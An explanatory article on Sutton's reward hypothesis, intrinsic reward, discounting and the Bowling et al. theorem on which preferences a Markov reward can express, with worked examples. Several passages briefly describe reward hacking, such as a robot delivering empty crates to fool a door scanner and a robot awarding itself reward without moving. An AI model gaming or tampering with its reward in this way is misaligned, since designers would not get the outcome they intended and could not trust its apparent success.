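# The reward hypothesis and intrinsic reward in reinforcement learning

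## What are reward, return and the reward hypothesis?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Reward is a number. The designer arranges for the program to receive a high number when things go well and a low one when they go badly, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program's behaviour to increase the total over time. Engineers have used this method to train walking robots and programs that play board games, and they now use it to tune language models.

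In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximizing a sum of numerical rewards. The hypothesis doesn't specify which rewards a designer should give. Some researchers reward a program for encountering something new or for learning, as well as for making progress on its task. These additional rewards are called intrinsic rewards.

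### The loop of action and reward

A reinforcement learning problem consists of an agent, which learns and chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward and a new observation, and the process repeats. In their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2018), Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, so a robot's motors and sensors usually count as environment even though they are inside the robot. Actions can range from setting a voltage to deciding to go to graduate school.

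The history is the full record of this exchange so far,

h = o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₙ, aₙ

where each o is an observation and each a is an action. A policy is the agent's rule for acting. In its most general form, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, adopt, the rule takes in the whole history and the latest observation and gives a probability for each available action.

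Histories grow without limit, so most of the theory works with a state instead. A state is a summary of the history that keeps everything in it that bears on what happens next. If a robot's battery level affects whether it will arrive, the battery level has to be part of the state. In symbols, a state s is good enough when

Pr(next state and reward | whole history, a) = Pr(next state and reward | s, a)

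for every action a. The policy then needs only the state, and π(a | s) stands for the probability of choosing action a in state s.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model whose states have this property. One function describes how its environment behaves:

p(s′, r | s, a)

p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′ and reward r. The agent usually does not know p and has to find out by acting.

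The return is the quantity the agent tries to make large. It is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1, and a delay of k steps multiplies a reward by γᵏ. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) describes two purposes of the discount factor. First, it keeps the return finite even if the interaction never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. Second, it puts more weight on near rewards than on distant ones, which generally encourages an agent to reach its goal sooner. Murphy also interprets discounting as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step. With γ = 0.9, the agent acts as though the interaction will last about ten steps on average.

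A return belongs to a single run, and runs differ, because environments are full of chance and a policy may itself involve some randomness. The value function averages over all of that. It gives the return to expect from a state s when the agent follows a policy π from there on:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, π]

### A delivery robot

Suppose that a delivery robot pays 1 for each step along its way and earns 10 on arrival, and that γ = 0.9. Two routes lead to the customer's door. The short one brings the rewards −1, −1, 10, and its return is

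−1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2

The long one brings −1, −1, −1, −1, 10, and its return is

−1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 + 0.6561 × 10 ≈ 3.12

An agent that maximises return takes the short route, even though nobody programmed it to hurry. It can learn to do this without a map by trying both routes and keeping a running average of the returns that follow each choice. The averages settle at 6.2 for the short route and 3.12 for the long one. A robot that tossed a fair coin at the fork would have a value of 4.66 there, halfway between the two.

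In this example, the penalty per step and the discount both encourage the robot to hurry, and either would be enough alone. With the penalty but no discount (γ = 1), the returns are 8 and 6. With the discount but no penalty, they are 8.1 and 6.56. With neither, both routes return 10, so the robot has no reason to prefer the shorter one or to hurry at all. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto on this problem, a maze robot receives +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, without discounting, and it never gets better at escaping. Too heavy a discount also fails, because at γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and that is −1 on either route.

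A robot that wanders for ever collects −1 at every step, so its discounted return is −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. A delivery with n steps of reward −1 before arrival has a return of −10 + 20 × 0.9ⁿ, which is always better than wandering but falls below zero once n reaches 7. If the robot can also stand in the depot for a reward of 0, the policy with the highest return delivers the parcels that are six of these steps away and leaves the ones that are seven away, although the designer probably wanted all the parcels delivered.

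### The hypothesis, phrase by phrase

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ...". He calls this signal reward. Nearly every phrase in the hypothesis contains an assumption, and Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) call it one of their field's dogmas in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*.

*Goals and purposes* is the loosest phrase in the hypothesis, and much of the dispute depends on how one interprets it. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) considered three kinds of goal: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories, which are the sequences of states and actions that an agent might go through. Bowling and colleagues take a goal to be a preference between histories or, when chance is involved, between probability distributions over histories. One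 attraction of their interpretation is that a person can hold such a goal before knowing anything about the environment. The customer can prefer histories in which the parcel comes early without knowing anything about the building, even though the building determines which histories are possible.

The phrase *well thought of as* makes the claim weaker than it may sound, because Sutton need not hold that someone who wants a parcel has a number in mind. Bowling and colleagues take the phrase to mean that, for any goal, there is some reward and some way of discounting for which ranking policies by return gives the same order as ranking them by the goal. The particular numbers have no meaning on this reading. Doubling every reward in the robot example would double both returns, and the short route would still have the higher one.

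The *expected value* is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and it doesn't reflect how much those outcomes vary. A corridor that returned 6.2 on half of all days and 0.1 on the other half would average 3.15, so it would rank just above the long route, which always returns 3.12, even if the customer strongly preferred predictability.

The phrase *cumulative sum* implies that rewards at different times add together, so a later gain can make up for an earlier loss. Most writers allow discounting, although the hypothesis doesn't mention it and a strict reading might seem to rule it out. Bowling and colleagues use the phrase to cover plain totals, discounted sums and the average reward per step, and they let the discount factor change from one transition to the next.

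Researchers differ on where reward is computed. Sutton and Barto always place the computation outside the agent, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. In Murphy's general picture of an agent in a large world, the agent computes its own reward by comparing its internal state with an internal goal. Bowling and colleagues allow both arrangements. If the goals are what they call subjective, the agent can work out the reward from its own observations, while if the goals are objective, an outside designer, who may see more than the agent does, supplies it.

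A *scalar* is a single number, not a list. Sutton and Barto give the example of a bioreactor, a vat of bacteria that makes a useful chemical. The state is a long list of sensor readings and ingredients, and an action is a pair of targets for temperature and stirring, but the reward is one number, such as the chemical's production rate. A manager who also cares about purity has to decide how to weigh it against rate before the learning starts.

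### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who argue about reward are often trying to answer different questions, and they can mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

According to the reward hypothesis, a reward can always express the goal. Abel and colleagues imagine Alice, a designer who has a task in mind, and Bob, a learner who will get only a signal from her. They ask whether there is always a reward function that conveys Alice's task to Bob. The answer depends on what numbers can describe, regardless of how well Bob learns, so mathematics can settle it once "goal" and "reward" have exact definitions.

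*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and colleagues, 2021) proposes that maximising reward is enough to drive behaviour that shows most if not all of the abilities studied in natural and artificial intelligence. This reward-is-enough hypothesis is distinct from Sutton's earlier reward hypothesis, although Sutton also co-wrote the 2021 paper and the two claims are connected. Bowling and colleagues note that John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Anyone who accepts both that definition and the reward hypothesis has to conclude that solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building AI. But this conclusion depends heavily on the definition. A reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise expresses the goal of winning at chess very precisely, yet a program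 that maximises it may be unable to do anything except play chess.

Even if a suitable reward exists, a designer may not find it, and training on it may not give the agent the intended goal. Suppose that the robot earns its 10 whenever a scanner at the door registers a crate, but the scanner cannot distinguish empty crates from full ones. Murphy describes the general pattern, which researchers call reward hacking, in which an agent maximises its reward but the user does not get what he or she wanted. Even when the reward is right, the agent may learn to do something else that earned the same reward in training, such as going to the door with the blue mat. *The Era of Experience*, a more recent paper by Silver and Sutton, proposes measurable signals in the world as a source of rewards for future agents. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a critical post,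 criticises the plan over these difficulties in giving an agent the intended goal.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

Extrinsic reward defines the task the designer wants done. For example, the robot receives 10 for delivering a parcel to the right door. Intrinsic reward is based on features of the agent's own experience or learning that do not define the task, such as a small bonus whenever the robot enters a corridor it has seldom visited. Researchers disagree about exactly where the border between the two lies.

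The corridor bonus is a version of what Murphy calls an exploration bonus. This bonus is large when the agent has tried an action in a given state only a few times, and the designer adds it to the ordinary reward in the hope that the agent will gather useful information. The need for such a bonus is clearest when the task reward is rare. In a building with hundreds of doors, a robot that doesn't know the layout may lose 1 per step for a very long time before it first earns the 10, and until then it gets the same reward in every corridor.

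## What role does the hypothesis play in Sutton and Barto's framework?

Sutton and Barto had been studying machines that maximise a signal for about twenty-five years before Sutton wrote the hypothesis down. In the prefaces to their textbook, they trace the idea to A. Harry Klopf, a senior US Air Force scientist trained in neurophysiology. Klopf thought his contemporaries put too much weight on systems that seek an equilibrium, such as a thermostat, which has nothing left to do once the room is warm enough. He argued that systems that try to maximise something are different in kind, and that they are key to important aspects of natural intelligence and to building artificial intelligence.

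Klopf helped to obtain Air Force money for a project at the University of Massachusetts in the late 1970s. Barto joined it as a postdoctoral researcher, and Sutton, who had been corresponding with Klopf as an undergraduate, joined as a graduate student. In 1979 they realised that the simplest of Klopf's ideas had received surprisingly little attention. This was the idea of a "hedonistic" learning system, one that "wants something" and adapts its behaviour to get more of a special signal from its environment. They had assumed that the pioneers of artificial intelligence had already explored it thoroughly, but most of them had moved on to other work, such as supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled with the right answer.

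Someone can build machines that seek reward without believing that every goal can be described as maximizing reward. Sutton added that broader claim in 2004, on a web page where he asked readers whether it was true, false, a definition or unfalsifiable. Sources credit the hypothesis differently. In the notes to their third chapter, Sutton and Barto write that the computer scientist Michael Littman suggested it to them. Abel and colleagues, who include Littman, call it "Sutton and Littman's reward hypothesis" in a post on their work on Markov reward, citing statements by Sutton from 2004 and Littman from 2017.

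Littman presented a bolder version in a 2015 tutorial, which Synced's *Research Talk Review* (2017) summarises. His "reinforcement-learning hypothesis" is that intelligent behaviour arises when an individual seeks to maximise its reward signals in a complex and changing world. This is closer to the later reward-is-enough hypothesis than Sutton's sentence, which is about goals and doesn't mention intelligence. In a guest lecture, Littman adapted an old saying to explain the appeal of the approach: give a man a need for fish and he'll figure it out (Bochman, *Markov Decision Processes*, 2022). Littman also listed doubts: maximising a total may not capture an aversion to risk or a wish for varied behaviour, good people don't usually pursue one goal single-mindedly, and it can take us time to find out which goals we should pursue.

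### What to achieve, and how

If the agent pursues whatever maximises its reward, the designer has to state the goal in the reward. Sutton and Barto conclude that reward should tell the agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it. In their example, a chess program should receive reward only for winning, not for taking pieces or controlling the centre, because it might otherwise find a way to take pieces even if that meant losing the game.

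Suppose a designer gives a chess program a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0.2 for each captured piece, without discounting. If the program captures two pieces and then gives checkmate, its return is 1.4. If it captures thirteen pieces and loses, its return is −1 + 2.6 = 1.6, so it does better by losing. Cutting the bonus to 0.05 makes every win score higher than every loss, but the program would still give up a good part of its winning chances for material, because it maximises expected return. Twelve extra captures add 0.6, as much as a rise of 30 percentage points in the chance of winning rather than losing.

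Designers often do know something about how to win, and Sutton and Barto would put that knowledge into the initial policy or the initial value function. For the value function they write

v̂(s, w) = wᵀx(s) + v₀(s)

where v₀(s) is the designer's guess at the value of state s, x(s) is a list of numerical features of the state, and w is a list of weights that start at zero and change with learning. Say the designer guesses 0.6 for a position with an extra knight, although the program in fact always loses from there. If each game moves the estimate halfway to the result, the estimate goes from 0.6 to −0.2, then −0.6, then −0.8. Experience corrects a bad guess about value, but it can't correct a bad reward, because the reward is the standard that the estimates are moving towards. Sutton and Barto add that even a guess of this kind won't always speed up learning.

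Under this rule, an agent may go a very long time without earning any reward. Bochman would consider rewarding a chess program for material, passed pawns and the like, to make it easier to work out which moves deserve credit. He has worked in advertising, where analysts have a similar difficulty deciding which of many adverts led to a purchase. He also warns, however, that the program might focus too much on the centre of the board. Sutton and Barto accept such rewards temporarily. The designer starts with a reward that the agent can earn easily and gradually changes it into the real one, a technique that the psychologist B. F. Skinner used on animals.

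The line between what an agent should achieve and how it should do so is also less clear than the chess example suggests. Sutton and Barto describe a robot arm that gets +1 for each object it puts in place and a small penalty for jerky motion, which sounds like advice on how to move. The penalty is legitimate if the designer wants smooth motion for its own sake, but it breaks the rule if he merely believes that smooth arms place more objects. The reward function is the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from reading it which one applies. Sutton and Barto also concede in their last chapter that an agent with limited time or computing power sometimes gets closer to the designer's goal by pursuing a different one.

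### Who computes the reward

Sutton and Barto treat reward as coming from outside the agent, even when hardware inside the robot computes it. If the delivery robot could set its own reward, there would be no task left, because it could award itself 10 at every step without moving. That would give it a return of 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, while the better of its two routes to the customer returns 6.2.

The agent's knowledge can still extend well past its boundary with the environment, and it may know exactly how its reward depends on its actions. Sutton and Barto compare this to a person who completely understands how a Rubik's cube works but can't solve it.

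In Sutton and Barto's framework, an agent is smaller than an animal or a robot. Their lecture slides describe a whole animal as many reinforcement learning agents together with other components. Reward is then more like a signal inside the animal's brain than a piece of food. Sutton and Barto allow it to depend on the larger system's memories, motivational states or even hallucinations, and on how much progress the learning is making. This is how intrinsic reward enters their framework. Later researchers redrew the agent-environment diagram to include an internal environment that supplies it.

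Sutton and Barto's rule that reward is computed outside the agent is a modeling convention, and it doesn't protect a physical reward mechanism from the robot being trained. If a delivery robot is rewarded when a scanner at the customer's door detects a crate, it can earn the reward by delivering an empty one, even though the scanner is outside the agent.

### From the hypothesis to artificial intelligence

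The inference that joins the hypothesis to McCarthy's definition of intelligence has four steps.

1. Achieving any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward.
2. Intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world.
3. So intelligence is the computational part of the ability to maximise expected sums of reward.
4. Reinforcement learning is the problem of computing behaviour that does this, so solving it would be sufficient for AI.

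Sutton found the conclusion attractive long before he stated the first premise. In a lecture on reward, Abel and Herrmann (2025) quote him as saying in 1992 that reinforcement learning is in a sense "the whole AI problem in a microcosm".

In step 4, "solving" has to mean finding a method that does well with any reward in any environment, using only the memory and time that a real machine has. A program that wins at chess maximises only one reward in one environment. Sutton and Barto regard optimal behaviour as an ideal that agents can only approximate. Their 2018 forecast was also more modest than the inference, since they expected reinforcement learning to be a critical component of agents with human-like abilities, which leaves room for other components.

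Sutton and Barto are also less committed to the first premise than its wording suggests. They defend it with examples such as walking and can-collecting robots, say that it has proved flexible in practice, and ask students to find goal-directed tasks that don't fit. On the slides, they ask whether a scalar reward is an adequate notion of a goal and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible". *The Reward Hypothesis is False* goes further, proving that no scalar Markov reward can express certain tasks that involve several objectives, risk aversion, or "modal" conditions, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

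If the hypothesis fails for some goals, the conclusion still holds for the others. Suppose that no reward captures the goal of making money while keeping the chance of ruin below some limit. A perfect reward maximiser would then lack that part of the ability to achieve goals but keep the rest. How serious this is depends on how many goals are like this one, and on whether a richer description of the state would allow a reward to capture them.

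The second premise is a definition, and it may not capture what people mean by intelligence. In an October 2021 conversation that AIhub published, an interviewer named Hanson suggested that general intelligence means having common strategies and talents that cover a large range of tasks. Sutton called this "kind of complicated" and offered McCarthy's definition as the simpler one. The chess program lacks the breadth that Hanson's account requires, but under McCarthy's definition it seems to have some intelligence with respect to a single goal.

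McCarthy's definition also leaves open what a goal is, and whether Klopf's thermostat has one. Sutton addressed this in a 2016 essay. According to Matuschak's reading notes, *Rich Sutton - The Definition of Intelligence*, he adopted the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a goal, relative to an observer, when treating it as having that goal helps the observer understand its behaviour.

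This answer makes the first premise harder to state precisely. An observer can describe any fixed behaviour as reward maximisation by imagining a reward of 1 whenever the system does what it was going to do anyway, and 0 otherwise. A rock maximises such a reward by lying still. If that were enough for having a goal, the first premise would be trivially true of every system, and the second would imply that rocks are intelligent. The word "useful" excludes the rock, because the observer learns nothing from the imaginary reward beyond what the rock's behaviour already showed. But usefulness comes in degrees and varies between observers, so having a goal must do so too, and the inference can't be as precise as its four steps make it look.

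The inference also does not help a designer find the right reward. An agent that maximises the wrong reward very well would count as intelligent under McCarthy's definition, so solving reinforcement learning could be sufficient for AI and still not produce AI that does what its designer wanted.

### One reward and many subtasks

Sutton and Barto want artificial agents to work on problems that have no immediate payoff, as people do when, for example, they learn as children to open doors before they have anywhere to go. Their last chapter lists the automatic choice of tasks among the open problems. An agent would set its own tasks, and the skills it acquired would become building blocks for later tasks that nobody had specified yet. This seems to fit awkwardly with a framework that has a single reward and a rule against rewarding subgoals.

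Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) set out a way to reconcile them in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, a twelve-step research programme. The agent as a whole has one reward. It also picks out features of its state, such as being next to a lift, and makes attaining each one a subtask. From each subtask it learns an option, a way of behaving with a rule for when to stop. It then learns a model that predicts where the option leads and how much reward the agent collects on the way, and it uses the model to plan.

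The form of the subtask comes from *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by Sutton, Machado, Holland and colleagues (2023). If an option starts at time t and stops K steps later, the agent learns it by maximising the expected value of

Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γᴷ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₖ + γᴷ[v(Sₜ₊ₖ) + b·xᵢ(Sₜ₊ₖ)]

The rewards here are those of the main task. The term v(Sₜ₊ₖ) is the agent's estimate of the stopping state's value on the main task, xᵢ is the feature the subtask is about, and b sets the size of a bonus for having that feature in the stopping state.

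Suppose two corridors lead the delivery robot to a lift. The short one takes two steps but crosses a wet floor, so its rewards are −1 and −8. The long one takes four steps at −1 each. The lift is worth 5 on the main task, the bonus for reaching it is 2, and γ = 0.9. The short corridor then scores −1 − 7.2 + 0.81 × 7 = −2.53, and the long one scores −3.439 + 0.6561 × 7 ≈ 1.15. The robot therefore learns to take the dry route, but it would learn to cross the wet floor if its subtask were to reach the lift in the fewest steps. Without the bonus, the long corridor would score about −0.16, so the robot wouldn't learn to reach the lift if it could stop where it was and score 0.

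The scheme doesn't break the rule about chess pieces because the bonus never enters the return of the main task. A subtask with a bonus for winning a knight could teach a chess program that skill, but the program's planner would use it only where the main value estimates favoured doing so. A badly chosen subtask wastes learning time but doesn't change the overall goal. Sutton, Machado and colleagues found that options of this kind were much more likely to be useful in planning than options that took the shortest path to a bottleneck, such as a doorway. Their test problems were small, though, so the results are only weak evidence about whether the method would work in a world as large as ours.

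Sutton's OaK (options and knowledge) architecture, presented in August 2025, turns the procedure into a loop. The agent constructs new features, poses subtasks for the most promising ones, learns options and models from them, plans with the models, and keeps the features that helped. The new skills can suggest more features, so the loop has no fixed end. OaK is a design and not yet a working system. It depends on neural networks that can keep learning without losing what they learned before, and Sutton and Barto noted in 2018 that deep learning was weak at this.

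Sutton has kept the same view of goals since. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he repeated McCarthy's definition and called having a goal the essence of intelligence. He denied that predicting the next word gives a language model a goal in the relevant sense, because the prediction isn't meant to change anything in the world. When Patel asked what a general agent's reward would be, Sutton answered that an animal's reward comes from avoiding pain and acquiring pleasure, and that there should also be a component for an increasing understanding of the environment, which he called a sort of intrinsic motivation.

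## Exactly which preferences can be written as a reward?

A Markov reward depends only on the agent's latest experience. Bowling and colleagues proved in 2023 that such a reward can express a goal exactly when the goal satisfies five axioms. The first four come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published them in the 1940s as conditions for rational choice under uncertainty. The fifth is new and concerns time. Whether Sutton's hypothesis is true therefore depends on whether all the goals that matter satisfy these axioms.

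### Goals as rankings of lotteries

In the proof, a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over finite histories. Each distribution is called a lottery, for example "the parcel arrives at noon with probability 0.9 and never arrives otherwise". A history that occurs with probability 1 counts as a lottery with one outcome. A ≿ B means that A ranks at least as high as B, and A ~ B means that they rank equally. The mixture pA + (1 − p)B is the lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise.

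The definition leaves out the environment, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards (2025)* also counts this as an advantage. The drawback is that the goal has to rank every lottery, including those that no policy could bring about.

### The four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

Completeness requires that, for any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both. A shopper who likes apples and bananas equally satisfies it, because indifference is a ranking, but a shopper who has no view about how they compare does not. Some philosophers think values such as justice and mercy are incomparable in this way.

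Transitivity requires that if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. A diner who prefers soup to salad, salad to pasta and pasta to soup violates it, and whichever dish he orders, he prefers another. No numbers can represent his preferences, with larger numbers for preferred dishes, because the number for soup would have to be larger than itself.

Independence requires that A ≿ B exactly when

pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C

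for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose a traveller prefers the train to the bus, and there is a 30% chance that snow will keep her at home whichever ticket she buys. Independence tells her to buy the train ticket anyway. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend the axiom by imagining that chance has already decided but nobody has revealed the result. If it has snowed, her choice of ticket makes no difference, and if it hasn't, she is better off with the train.

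Continuity requires that if A ≿ B ≿ C, then some probability p makes pA + (1 − p)C as good as B. If A is £100, B is £40 and C is nothing, some chance of winning £100 must be worth the same as £40 for certain. The axiom is harder to accept when C is a disaster. It rules out preferring £100 to £40 but refusing to accept any chance of disaster, however tiny, to get the larger sum.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking satisfies these four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≿ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. The standard proof gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, then finds the utility of any other outcome by comparing it with lotteries between those two. Suppose the best outcome is £100 and the worst is nothing. If £40 for certain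 is exactly as good as a 60% chance of £100 and a 40% chance of nothing, then £40 has a utility of 0.6. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, because multiplying all the utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the ranking.

### A reward that depends on the whole history

These four axioms are already enough for a reward of a kind. Let t be a transition, which is one observation together with the action that follows it, and let h·t be the history h with t added at the end. Define the reward for t as the change in utility that it brings:

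r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Suppose the utility of a history goes from 0 to 2, then to 1, then to 5 as it gets longer. The rewards are the changes in utility, 2, −1 and 4, which add up to 5. The total always equals the utility of the finished history minus that of the empty one, so maximising expected total reward is the same as maximising expected utility. Bowling and colleagues conclude that, with a reward like this, the hypothesis holds trivially for anyone who accepts the four axioms.

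Such a reward is of little practical use, however. The same transition can bring a different reward after every history, so whoever computes the reward may need to remember everything that has happened. With 4 observations and 5 actions, there are 20 transitions but about 10 trillion histories of ten steps, and each history could have its own utility. A Markov reward needs only 20 numbers, one for each transition, plus another 20 if the discount also varies by transition. The fifth axiom is the condition under which a Markov reward is enough.

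### The fifth axiom

Stating the axiom requires a way to describe how strong a preference is without using numbers for utility. Suppose that a person prefers A to B by as much as she prefers C to D. In terms of utility,

u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D)

and therefore

½u(A) + ½u(D) = ½u(B) + ½u(C)

The second equation means that she is indifferent between two coin tosses, one between A and D and the other between B and C. We can therefore compare the strength of two preferences by asking which coin toss she would choose. If the first preference is only a fraction as strong as the second, the same method works with a biased coin.

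Now write t·A for transition t followed by A. The axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, requires a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 for each transition such that, for all A and B,

[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A

In words, putting t first multiplies every difference in preference by γ(t):

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

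When γ(t) = 1, the coin is fair. Suppose A is a holiday, B is a visit to the dentist, and t is a day in bed with a cold. In one lottery, the cold delays the holiday if the holiday comes up. In the other, it delays the dentist visit if that comes up. The chance of a cold is one half in both, and under the axiom with γ(t) = 1, the person is indifferent between the two lotteries. Someone impatient for the holiday would rather delay the dentist, so her γ(t) is below 1. If γ(t) = 0, nothing after t matters, as when t ends a game.

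The condition is demanding because a single γ(t) has to work for every pair A and B. Goals that need memory can fail to meet it, because an earlier event may reverse a later preference, and multiplying a difference by a number from 0 to 1 never reverses its sign.

### The theorem in three lines

The derivation is short. Write ε for the empty history.

1. Adding a constant to u changes no preference, so set u(ε) = 0.
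2. Apply the axiom with A = h and B = ε, take utilities, and multiply through by 1 + γ(t). This gives u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h).
3. The term with u(ε) vanishes. Call u(t) the reward r(t), and read off u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Using the last formula again on each later step of a history t₁, t₂, t₃ gives

u = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃)

This is a discounted return whose discount can differ between transitions. If every γ(t) is 0.9 and the rewards are −1, −1 and 10, it equals 6.2, the return of the delivery robot's short route.

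For example, suppose u(A) = 10, u(B) = 4, r(t) = −1 and γ(t) = 0.5. Then u(t·A) = −1 + 5 = 4 and u(t·B) = −1 + 2 = 1, so the difference in utility falls from 6 between A and B to 3 between t·A and t·B. The weights in the axiom are 2/3 and 1/3, so its two sides are equal: the left is 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 4 = 4, and the right is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 10 = 4.

Those four utilities are enough to calculate γ(t) = 3/6 = 0.5 and r(t) = 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −1, which together determine the value of t followed by anything else. If the person valued t with nothing after it at −3 instead of −1, her preferences would violate the axiom, and no Markov reward could express them.

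The converse also holds. For any reward and discount, u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) equals r(t) for every h, so it is the same for A and B. Rearranging that equality gives the axiom. The five axioms therefore describe exactly the goals that a Markov reward can express.

Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that recovers the reward and discount from preferences. It sorts the single transitions together with each transition repeated twice, then assigns each a value from its break-even point between the best and the worst. If t is worth −1 and t twice in a row is worth −1.5, then γ(t) = 0.5, because u(t·t) = r(t)(1 + γ(t)). Repeating a transition with a reward of 0 gives 0 whatever the discount, so it would need a different continuation. The number of operations grows only slightly faster than the number of transitions. But for a robot with a camera, every possible image is a separate observation,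 so even one comparison per transition would be far too many to ask of a person.

### From histories to policies

The axioms concern preferences over finite histories, but an agent may run forever. To compare policies, Bowling and colleagues look at the distribution each policy produces over histories of length n in a given environment. They count policy π₁ as at least as good as π₂ if, beyond some length N, the distribution from π₁ always ranks at least as high as the one from π₂. The ranking may switch any number of times before N.

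Suppose one robot receives a reward of 1 per step, while another receives −50 at the start for acquiring a map and then 2 per step, without discounting. The second robot's total is lower before step 50 and higher after it, so its policy is better under the rule. Comparing infinite sums would not rank the two policies, because both totals grow without limit. The rule covers both tasks with a deadline and tasks that never end, and it always ranks a policy with a higher average reward per step above one with a lower average.

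Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this a natural view of what it means to prefer a policy, but only one choice among others. It has some odd results. With γ = 0.5, a policy that earns 2 once and then nothing has the same infinite return as a policy that earns 1 at every step, since the second policy's discounted total approaches 2. The first policy is still strictly better under the rule because its total is ahead at every finite length. Two policies whose totals alternate between 1 and 0, with one at 1 whenever the other is at 0, cannot be compared under the rule, even though preferences over the lotteries are complete.

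The rule also excludes one kind of counterexample from the 2021 paper on Markov reward. Suppose a designer accepts a robot only if it would turn left in a room that it never enters. No reward can rank a policy that would turn left above an otherwise identical one that would turn right, because both lead to the same experience. Bowling and colleagues don't count this demand as a goal, since their definition requires policies that produce the same distribution over histories to rank equally. Someone who also cares about what an agent would have done will find that definition too narrow.

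### Whose observations count

The theorem as described so far covers subjective goals, where the agent computes the reward from its own observations. Such a goal cannot distinguish situations that look the same to the agent. If a full crate and an empty one produce identical sensor readings, the agent cannot have a subjective goal of delivering full crates.

For objective goals, Bowling and colleagues replace the agent's observations with the designer's, which may include the inside of the crate. The axioms now apply to her ranking of her own histories. The same proof gives a reward r(ō) and a discount γ(ō) for each of her observations ō. She then sends the agent rewards that she has already discounted:

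rᵢ = γ(ō₁) × … × γ(ōᵢ₋₁) × r(ōᵢ)

On the delivery robot's short route, the agent receives −1, −0.9 and 8.1 and adds them up to get 6.2. It still receives one number per step, as usual, but that number no longer depends only on the latest observation. A step that gives a reward of −1 at the start gives −0.81 two steps later, so the designer has to keep track of the running product of the discounts. Bowling and colleagues mention the alternative of sending the reward and the discount as separate signals, which removes that difficulty but gives the agent two numbers instead of the single number in the hypothesis.

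### The work of Pitis, and of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh

The theorem completes a line of work that began with doubts about the discount factor. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) found that an ordinary MDP with one fixed discount can't represent every reasonable set of preferences. In his example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. It can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50, and several routes that include jumps have utilities of their own. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the high path and the routes with jumps imply −30 for the low path and −20 for the middle one. Both values are wrong, and they rank the middle path above the low one, which should be higher. No other fixed discount below 1 solves this in a model with three states.

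Pitis ranked pairs of a starting state and a policy, and added three axioms to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. The agent must be indifferent between policies that produce identical behaviour from where it starts. The plans it prefers before taking an action must be the ones it prefers after taking it. And following a policy for n steps before switching to another must approach the value of never switching as n grows. From these he derived

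U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)]

where aΠ means taking action a in state s and following policy Π afterwards, and s′ is the next state. The factor Γ plays the part of the discount, but it depends on the state and action, and at some steps it can be greater than 1, provided that there is discounting in the long run. Earlier economists had ruled that out by considering an agent that repeats one such step for ever. Pitis replied that an agent need not have preferences about impossible sequences, just as a chess program need not evaluate a game in which it plays the same pawn move over and over.

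He also showed that if a set of preferences meets his axioms and has a best policy, then for any fixed discount γ below 1, an ordinary MDP can be given a reward that makes the same policy best. However, the formula for that reward uses the utilities of the best policy, so a designer would have to solve the task before writing the reward. The reward can also rank the other policies in the wrong order. An agent that never finds the best policy, which probably includes any agent in a complicated world, could then improve its return while getting worse at what the designer wanted.

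Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh simplified the approach by ranking lotteries over finite sequences of states and actions in a Markov environment. They considered three successively stronger conditions and found the form of utility corresponding to each.

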